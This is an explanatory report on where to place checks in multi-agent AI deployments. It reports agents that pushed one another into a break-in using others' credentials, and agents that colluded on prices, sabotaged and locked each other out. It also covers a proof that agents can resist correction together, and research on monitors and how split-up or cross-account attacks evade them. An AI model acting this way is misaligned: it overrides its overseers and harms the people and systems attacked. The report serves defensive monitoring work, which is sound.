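### How much of the break-in was emergent?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An agent working alone would have had no reason to run such an experiment, because it would have learned the result only after its run had ended.

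Agents also influenced one another's decisions. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. A check on the first agent could have detected both its doubt and the attack that followed, but explaining the change would have required the other agent's message. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. Some declined, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

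But that 90% doesn't measure how far a group can push ordinary agents to misbehave, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson suggests that this made them more receptive to a justification for going further. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test.

Under the strict definition, the break-in was not an emergent violation, because individual agents broke rules that applied to each of them. They used other people's credentials, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The communication comes closer to an emergent violation. In May, agents wrote their notes with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, and a note became a message only when another agent read it. But the reasoning of the agent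 that wrote the note often showed that it hoped to reach others.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later ran its automatic reviewer, which examines individual actions, on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another test, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Narrow checks that were not in place could therefore have caught or prevented much of the harm.

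OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The dates are consistent with this claim. Agents started a new message board at about 16:00 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. The monitor would have had to recognise the problem within the first 36 hours to give a day's warning, and agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning throughout that time.

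But OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight. For its review of the incident, it had improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour that had just occurred, and the next incident may involve different behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not test the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards. The events of 27 June also show that an alert may not be enough. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

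The evidence about the group is also limited. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cautions that OpenAI could redact the METR account, and that the automated analysis behind it may have been too favorable to the agents. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to read the records, and they warn that this model may have understated deception and exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

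The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in separate test runs coordinating through public code repositories. A check that starts afresh with each run misses material left by earlier runs. On 19 July, for instance, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

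### Overload, prices and sabotage

Experiments make it easier to separate the effect of a group from the faults of its members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of Claude agents.

In one, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each request was valid, and the harm came from the total number. But a check on one agent could have detected the unusual request rate, much as Facebook can count one account's invitations without mapping its contacts. A quota for each agent would also have limited the overload.

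In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If the product costs each seller 10 and two sellers charge 15, either can take all the customers by charging 14.99. The other then has a reason to charge less, and the price falls towards 10.

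When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A check that read one agent's messages could have caught this because the offer to cooperate was explicit. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. There were no messages showing an agreement, and each price might have looked reasonable on its own.

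Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices are not enough evidence of it, because sellers who compete hard also end up with equal prices, close to cost. A group-level check would have to compare prices with costs and ideally test whether a seller responds when another changes its price. Anthropic gives no price level for the agents without a private channel, so it is hard to judge how much customers would have lost.

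In the sabotage experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. It told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and did not tell them about one another. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disabled accounts and planted malicious code.

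A check on any one agent could have detected these attacks. Finding the cause required comparing the three sets of instructions, which the operator could have done before starting the agents. Stopping the most aggressive agent would have ended the damage but would not have resolved which language to use.

With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some runs that ended in a truce, Mythos models had first locked the other agents out and only later restored their access. A check that examined only the final state would have missed the lockout.

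Groups can also fail when every member acts in good faith. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together would have reversed the decision. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with only 17–36% for the other models. A check on one agent might find its vote reasonable given the information it had. To detect the mistake, a check would need the private facts of all four agents.

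### Why copies of a model fail together

Copies of a model have the same training and therefore the same habits and blind spots. They differ only in the instructions, information and tools they receive, and in the randomness that many systems use when generating text. Two copies facing the same situation will often make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their version of a program "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, agents all stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

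Correlation between agents' mistakes leaves the average number of mistakes unchanged but makes a mass failure much more likely. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake, so that on average one agent makes it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents make it is less than one in ten million. If all the agents always respond alike, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make it. The data centres in Virginia had a similar problem when many of them switched to backup power on the third dip in voltage.

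Having three copies of a model vote on whether an action is safe adds little, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes, as three relays with the same incorrect setting would. Anderson recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Two models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from one agent to another and misbehaviour that many agents pick up from the same source, such as a website or a shared code repository. A check on messages might detect the first kind, but the second may involve no messages. To detect it, an operator would have to notice that many agents had changed their behaviour after reading the same thing.

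Both kinds of influence may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Agents clearly copied one another's methods, but Wijk and colleagues also found that two of them had separately invented personal mailboxes on the message board within about five hours of each other. Close timing alone therefore does not prove that two agents communicated.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Similarity between copies can also make checking easier. If a mistake breaks a local rule, an operator who finds it in one copy can look for it in all the others. Harm is harder to catch when it arises only because many copies make the same individually harmless choice at once.

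### Can agents that accept correction resist it as a group?

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together.

They start with a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which is negative if it does harm, and switching off has a value of 0. The person knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

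1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is uncertain about u and considers its possible values to be normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Waiting is worthwhile if the agent is uncertain enough to benefit from the person's knowledge. With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

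In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and −0.48 if only the other agent's runs. If both run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives the value each agent expects from each outcome, with agent 1's listed first.

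| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels its campaign, agent 1 does best by waiting, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. Agent 2 likewise does best by waiting if agent 1 cancels, so a test of either agent alone would find it corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, because the manager might otherwise approve only the campaign that agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent could do better by changing its own choice.

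The proof is sound for this model, but the example depends on a small margin, since agent 1 gains only 0.02 by launching when agent 2 waits. If that difference were reversed, both agents waiting would also be stable. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has such an example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act, and either outcome is stable. The outcome then depends on what each system expects the other to do, so giving the systems a reliable way to signal that they will wait might be enough to prevent the failure.

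The effect disappears if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that would each wait alone also wait as a group, however many there are. But a small departure from this condition can bring the effect back. Suppose both actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum, and an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. If it expects the other agent to act, the expected value of its own action rises to 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it no longer waits.

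Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure occurs with many other ways of combining the two values. But their definition of "incorrigible" also covers an agent that switches itself off instead of waiting, which is usually much less dangerous than acting without permission. In one of the cases they plot, every failure with a stable outcome involves an agent switching itself off.

The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and keep their beliefs despite each knowing that the other disagrees. Agrawal and colleagues did not test real AI agents. Each agent in their model only tries to prevent a decision it expects to be bad, so the agents aren't conspiring against the manager. An agent can prevent the decision by launching, because a launch overrides the manager's switch. If software outside the agents' control held every launch until the manager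 approved it, they could not do this, whatever they expected of each other.

### Teams of agents and the rules they lose

Some experimental evidence suggests that teams of AI agents follow rules less well than single agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 12 tasks, in which the AI either advised businesses as a consultancy or built software products. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed ethical rules less closely. The difference remained when the researchers excluded cases in which the AI refused the task, and it also appeared in a sample rated by people who did not know which kind of system had produced the work.

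The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow subtasks tended to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole project, and agents that behaved well failed to correct others that did not. The first problem resembles what happened with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software engineers did not have a rule that mattered for the whole landing. Repeating the project's limits in every subtask might help, but an agent can apply a limit only if it has the relevant facts. For example, an agent writing an advertisement cannot tell whether a claim about a product is true if only another agent has the test results.

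A check on the finished work could compare the advertisement with those results. It might not reveal which agent had dropped the limit, so the operator would also need a record of how the team had divided the task. Shen and colleagues studied only two settings, and they drew their explanation from transcripts without testing it by changing how the teams divided their work.

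## How much more do AI monitors catch when they read across sessions and accounts?

Reliably detecting the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would have required combining records from several sessions or accounts. Researchers have built monitors that do this, and a few have measured how much more these monitors catch. The size of the gain depends on what narrower monitors already catch.

### One exchange

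*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that check an exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set them to refuse 0.1% of traffic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Such checks can take very little computation. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already produced while reading the text. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 54 billion for the model itself. In tests on stored attacks, probes did about as well as separate classifiers. An operator can therefore run a probe on all its traffic and use slower checks only on what the probe flags.

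A classifier may read the earlier conversation as context, but it loses that context when the user starts a new session.

### A conversation as it grows

Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues built an early conversation monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). After each new request, it judges what all the requests so far could achieve together. They also published a test set of agent tasks, each made up of requests that look harmless one by one. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

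Later designs analyse the conversation more explicitly. At every turn, *TRACE* (2026) rereads the dialogue, picks out cues, scores two hypotheses about it and then chooses how to respond. *THRD* (2026) combines a judgement of the user's cumulative intent with a check on the model's replies. The reply check runs only after the user has received the reply, and it influences the decision at the next turn. The rationale is that one partly helpful reply seldom completes the harm. This seems right for most replies, but the check cannot block the final reply that does complete it.

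Rereading also takes more computation as a conversation gets longer. If a conversation has 50 turns of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 1,275 turns in total, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

### The whole trajectory

An agent's trajectory includes the user's messages, the agent's actions and the results its tools return. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, most of them partly written by a language model. In some transcripts, the user has split a harmful task into parts. Others contain a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

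The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections, so what a monitor evaluates can matter as much as how much it reads.

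AUC does not measure when a monitor raises its alarm. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls between those points. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would come too late. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on divided tasks, including monitors with an AUC of 0.95. A monitor with a good AUC may therefore be adequate for an audit but poor at blocking harmful actions in time.

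Longer records can also distract a monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors often did better when they were given less information. In another study they cite, an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. A monitor that kept running notes on suspicious signs caught it, but monitors that were only given more history missed it. Neither result contradicts the total variation bound, which applies to the best possible check.

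### Several sessions by one user

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, first measured whether using separate sessions helps an attacker. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session for each part. They counted an attempt as successful if the models supplied at least half of what the task required. Attempts succeeded in 18.7% of runs with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

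They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used the same language model.

| Detector | What it reads | Attacks caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | A checklist filled in across all of a user's sessions | 75.0% | About 95% |

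For Magnet, experts list the components that each known type of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks which components the assistant's answers supplied. If one session supplies components 1 and 3, the next supplies 3 again and a third supplies 4, the user has three components in total. Magnet raises an alarm when a user has collected a large enough share of the components on any one list.

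Most of the improvement came from joining the sessions at all, since compression had already raised the share of attacks caught by 27 points. If half the scenarios were harmful, as Isak and Dressman's description of a balanced set suggests, the figures imply that Magnet also flagged more harmless scenarios, about 3.6% compared with about 1.8% for the per-session detector.

Magnet cannot detect an attack that nobody has listed. Its ticks never expire, so a heavy user might gradually collect a suspicious set of them by accident. The test also assumed that each attacker uses only one account.

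Giving a monitor every session in full may work less well than giving it selected fragments. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested a monitor that received every message from every session in order. In one set of scenarios, the attacks were diluted with other traffic. In another, Azarafrooz had reworded the attacks to make them much harder to see within a single session. The monitor caught about half as large a share of the attacks in the second set, although the whole log fitted easily into the model's input. A monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments did better on both sets. The result is suggestive at best, because each set had only 54 scenarios and Azarafrooz used models from one company with first-draft instructions.

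An attacker can try to defeat a selective memory by filling it. When Isak and Dressman flooded the history with copies of one session, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while recall for Magnet, which keeps a checklist that copies add nothing to, fell from 73% to 66%.

### Linking accounts

A monitor that follows one user still misses an attack split among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on such attacks, built from difficult computer-security exercises. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught only about 20% of them, although it caught essentially all attacks that a user split up within one conversation.

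Their defence handles each new request as follows:

1. **Score the request.** A standard monitor reads the request with its context and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Find similar requests.** Software converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of requests from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
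3. **Store the evidence.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
4. **Decide whether to look further.** Most requests go straight through. The defence escalates a request if its own score is high, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from several sessions.
5. **Read across accounts.** A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

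Step 4 adds up weak signals. Suppose the defence escalates any single request that scores above 0.8, and any cluster whose four highest scores total more than 1.8. Four clustered requests from different accounts that each score 0.5 would pass individually, but their total of 2.0 triggers a review. In step 5, the model's instructions are to treat matching evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions a vulnerability.

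Clustering makes the method fast enough to use as a gate. With 100,000 stored conversations in 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. For about 99% of the traffic, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor alone. The rest had to wait for the model that reads across accounts.

### What Brown and colleagues found

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in harmless traffic and repeated the test five times with new samples of that traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

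| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better in every comparison. At a ratio of a hundred to one, it could catch 85% of campaigns while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard monitor. The difference between 55% and 65.8% is smaller, equal to five or six of the 50 tasks.

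Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The standard monitor judges each context separately, so the amount of other traffic shouldn't affect it. Its drop from 75% to 55% presumably reflects the stricter limit on false alarms. Other traffic does affect the cross-account monitor, because harmless requests join the same clusters as harmful ones. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it had to refuse around 3% of harmless conversations at ten to one but 4.3% at a hundred to one.

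A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, which is a generous definition. A monitor that refused 1.47% of conversations at random would catch about 14% of ten-conversation campaigns. An attacker may also have obtained most of what they wanted before the first refusal, so Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps before detection. The 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the cross-account monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. These figures partly reflect missed campaigns, because those count at their full length and both monitors missed more than 1% of campaigns.

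Six people then attacked the defence for two months with full access to its scores and clusters, using 1,159 user identities. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. The defence caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, because the attackers reused variants of the same attempt across accounts. But the cross-account model missed 18% of the 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead it.

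The simulated traffic leaves out much of what makes a real service difficult to monitor. The harmless conversations came mainly from public collections of programming, customer-service and web-browsing tasks, which probably include few of the professional security tests that most resemble an attack. The policy used in the experiment could also block legitimate defensive work. The collections don't include cases like a class of 200 students submitting the same security exercise on one evening, which would form the kind of cluster the defence is designed to detect. Most importantly, real attacks are likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

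### A thousand false alarms for every campaign

Suppose a service has one harmful campaign for every 100,000 conversations, and its monitor flags every campaign but also 1% of harmless conversations. The monitor then raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same point about systems that detect computer intrusions.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If a check flags a share *r* of campaigns and a share *f* of harmless conversations, then

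odds that an alarm is true = odds before the check × *r* / *f*.

Here the odds before the check are 1 to 100,000, and *r*/*f* is 1/0.01, or 100, so the odds after the check are 1 to 1,000. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, a second stage has to improve the odds by another factor of 1,000. To do that, it must reject 99.9% of the false alarms if it keeps every real campaign, or 99.92% if it keeps only 80% of the campaigns.

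The next table assumes a service with 10 million conversations a day, and so 100 campaigns, and a second stage that keeps them all.

| False alarms the second stage rejects | False alarms left per campaign | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 100 |

Even the third row would be a heavy workload for human reviewers. At ten minutes each, 1,000 false alarms would take 167 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 21 people.

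The second stage has a harder task than the first, because the only harmless conversations that reach it are those that already looked suspicious. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second stage is more likely to be right if it has evidence the first stage lacked, such as related requests from other accounts, the age of the account, or a customer's permission to test a particular system.

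No result so far comes close to what this example requires. In Brown and colleagues' test, the system refused 1.47% of harmless conversations after the cross-account model had made its decision. If that rate held at one campaign per 100,000 conversations, the service would refuse about 2,200 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught. Even a 0.1% refusal rate would produce 100 false alarms for each campaign. Magnet's alarms were right about 95% of the time in a balanced test, but if only one user in 100,000 were an attacker, the same error rates would produce roughly 4,800 false alarms for each attack caught.

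These figures depend on how rare we assume attacks are. If one conversation in 1,000 belonged to a separate campaign, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only ten false alarms for each true one. Internal tests such as those before the Hugging Face break-in may have much higher rates of misbehaviour than ordinary use, which would make alarms there more likely to be correct.

### When accounts cannot be linked

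Brown and colleagues' defence works only if related requests resemble one another. *TwinGate* (2026) also looks for related requests in mixed traffic, without account data, and reports much better results than earlier defences. But similar requests may come from unrelated people.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service cannot tell which accounts belong together and attackers can keep trying, a monitor that sees only requests cannot reliably stop tasks split across accounts without also refusing many harmless users. Their remedies either supply better evidence about who is behind the accounts or limit what an attacker can do with the answers. They include reliable identity, reputation, payment, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials, trusted evidence of what happened afterwards, and restrictions on tools.

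Requiring a payment card, for instance, makes each new account more expensive and gives the operator a detail to compare across accounts. A privacy-preserving credential could let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. Restricting an agent's tools so that it cannot reach outside computers reduces the harm it can do, whoever controls it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such measures restrict access. A strict identity check would exclude people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, and a determined attacker might buy or steal a verified account.

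### The privacy cost, and what summaries can do

A monitor can read across sessions only if the operator keeps them. Anthropic has been moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for misuse across requests. Keeping sessions can also protect customers, for example by helping the operator detect that someone has stolen an account and is using it against its owner. But people tell AI models about their health, work and families, and keeping sessions for longer exposes more of this to theft, legal demands or misuse by staff. In Brown and colleagues' design, a model also reads one person's conversation to judge another person's request. At realistic rates of attack, most of the people whose conversations it reads will have done nothing wrong.

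Summarising tools are a partial answer. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

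Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the accounts violated its rules against coordinated abuse. Staff investigated them, found a coordinated network and removed it.

To act on such a pattern, Anthropic has to give up some privacy protection. When it runs Clio for safety, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff have access, and they may read flagged conversations. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio alone. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Because Clio runs on samples of past traffic, it can serve as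 a monitor but not as a gate.

Even the more private version may leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data, extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack became less effective as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic questioned how feasible it would be in practice but accepted that this kind of attack poses a risk.

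Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. Anthropic also passes summaries of apparent misuse to its safety staff. Anthropic (2026) reports that the outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, and that auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider someone who both adds conversations and reads the published results, and they argue for formal guarantees.

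The best-known formal guarantee is *differential privacy*. It requires that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. This also limits detection. If a campaign uses *k* accounts that belong to different people as far as the system knows, no check that reads only the published results can have a detection advantage greater than

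(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^(kε) + 1).

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points for one account, 46 for ten and 99 for fifty. A summary with this guarantee could therefore reveal a fifty-account campaign while concealing almost everything about any one of the accounts. To find a single dangerous account, the operator would still have to examine that account's records.

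## Where should a deployment of AI agents put its checks?

Checks that read across accounts raise many false alarms and expose private conversations, so it makes sense to use them only for rules that a narrower check can't enforce. An operator can work through each rule in five steps:

1. Write down what must be true of the deployment as a whole.
2. Decide which class of violation a breach would be.
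3. Find the narrowest view that can reveal a breach.
4. Compare how fast the harm can happen with how fast the operator can detect and stop it.
5. Choose where the check runs and what it may stop.

Suppose a firm has 200 AI agents that order supplies. Each may spend up to $5,000 a month, and all of them together may spend up to $250,000. The firm stays within its limit only if the agents spend an average of $1,250 or less. If every agent places one order for $4,900, each order passes that agent's check, but the total is $980,000. The 52nd order takes the total over the firm's limit.

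### From rules to views

Even a simple spending limit needs a precise definition. The firm has to decide, for example, whether an order counts toward the limit when an agent places it or when the firm pays the invoice 30 days later. If only payments counted, all 200 agents could place their orders before the total changed.

The table applies the procedure to seven rules the firm might have.

| Rule | Class | Narrowest view | Suitable check |
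|---|---|---|---|
| Agents buy only from approved suppliers | Local | One order | Block the order |
| No agent spends more than $5,000 a month | Sequence | One agent's orders this month | Keep a running total for each agent and block any excess |
| Two agents must not buy the same equipment for the same office | Relational | Orders from all agents that serve the office | Hold the second order and ask the office |
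| All agents together spend no more than $250,000 a month | Aggregate | Every order this month | Depends on how fast the agents buy |
| A supplier's name alone must not change an agent's choice | Cross-run | Two or more runs with the names swapped | Test before deployment and repeat regularly |
| Suppliers must not resell the firm's data | Outside-boundary | None | Send less data, and agree on audits by contract |
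| Stopping agents must not leave orders half finished | Check-caused | Orders and the actions of the checks | Let orders already under way finish, and rehearse a stop |

Only some of these rules need broad monitoring. To check that a supplier is approved, the firm needs only the current order and the list of approved suppliers, so it has no reason to collect agents' conversations for this check.

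The procedure can't produce checks for rules that nobody has thought of, but testing the assembled system may reveal some of those rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their earlier report for the Australian government, suggests starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions in an isolated environment, then adding more. It also suggests introducing faults on purpose, such as late replies or contradictory results from tools, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them.

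### Time to harm and time to detect

The time to detect includes waiting for the next reading, judging it and getting a stop command to the agents. Suppose the firm computes its total every ten minutes and needs another minute to block further orders. If the agents place 20 orders a minute, they break the limit after 2.6 minutes. By the first reading, all 200 agents have placed their orders.

The same check can work if the agents buy more slowly. At one order a minute, they can spend another $53,900 in the 11 minutes before a block takes effect, so the firm should stop them once a reading reaches $196,100. In general,

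stopping threshold = limit − orders per minute × order size × delay in minutes.

With orders of $4,900 and a delay of 11 minutes, the threshold falls below zero at about 4.6 orders a minute, so no setting works above that rate.

The firm can hold every order for 15 minutes before sending it to the supplier, instead of speeding up detection. Each order then appears in at least one total before it leaves, and the firm can cancel any excess. This turns the periodic total into a gate, but every order reaches the supplier 15 minutes later.

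Human review usually takes longer than computing a total automatically. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 200 orders, the work takes ten hours. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a constant stream of approval requests tend to approve them by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. The firm might reserve human review for new suppliers and unusually large orders.

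AI monitors have the same timing problem. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed their work afterwards, and OpenAI planned to have it evaluate actions before they ran. A monitor can prevent an action that causes immediate harm only if it checks the action before it runs.

### Quotas or a shared ledger

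The firm could give each agent a quota of $1,250. The 200 quotas add up to the overall limit of $250,000, so the agents can't exceed it however fast they buy, and they don't need to communicate. But an agent that needs a $3,000 machine can't buy it, even if the other 199 have spent nothing.

A shared ledger avoids this. Before placing an order, each agent must reserve the money in the ledger, which rejects the reservation if the total would exceed $250,000. The ledger has to check the total and record the reservation in a single step. Otherwise two agents could both reserve the last $5,000, just as two students both got the last place in the Wellesley class.

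If the ledger fails, the firm must stop all purchases or let agents buy without the check. A second copy helps only if the two stay in contact. If they lose contact and each keeps approving orders up to the full limit, the agents could spend $500,000. With three copies, the firm can require two to approve each order, so at least one of them will have recorded the previous order. But if two copies fail, the firm can't buy anything.

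Quotas and a ledger can also work together. The firm could reserve $500 for each agent, $100,000 in total, and put the remaining $150,000 in a pool that the ledger controls.

| Arrangement | Most the agents can spend | Largest order | If the ledger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual limits only | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Not applicable |
| Quotas of $1,250 | $250,000 | $1,250 | Not applicable |
| Ledger that blocks without approval | $250,000 | $5,000 | No purchases |
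| $500 quotas and a shared pool | $250,000 | $5,000 | Up to $500 per agent |

The mixed arrangement keeps small purchases going during a breakdown but leaves less money for large ones. It allows 34 orders of $4,900, compared with 51 under the ledger alone, because the other agents' $500 reserves are unavailable.

Agents that can create other agents weaken any quota. If each of the 200 agents creates one helper with its own $1,250, the total allowance doubles. A helper should therefore spend from its parent's quota. Reid and colleagues similarly say that permissions should get narrower each time one agent delegates work to another.

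The ledger also needs to control the payment itself. If the agents hold the firm's card details and are only instructed to check the ledger first, an agent can skip that step. The firm can prevent this by keeping the card details in separate payment software that pays only for approved orders.

### The end-to-end argument

An argument from computer networking also favours checking where a task is completed. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that only the applications at the ends of a communication system have the information needed to perform some functions completely and correctly. The network between them can at best provide a partial version of these functions, which may still be worth having if it improves performance.

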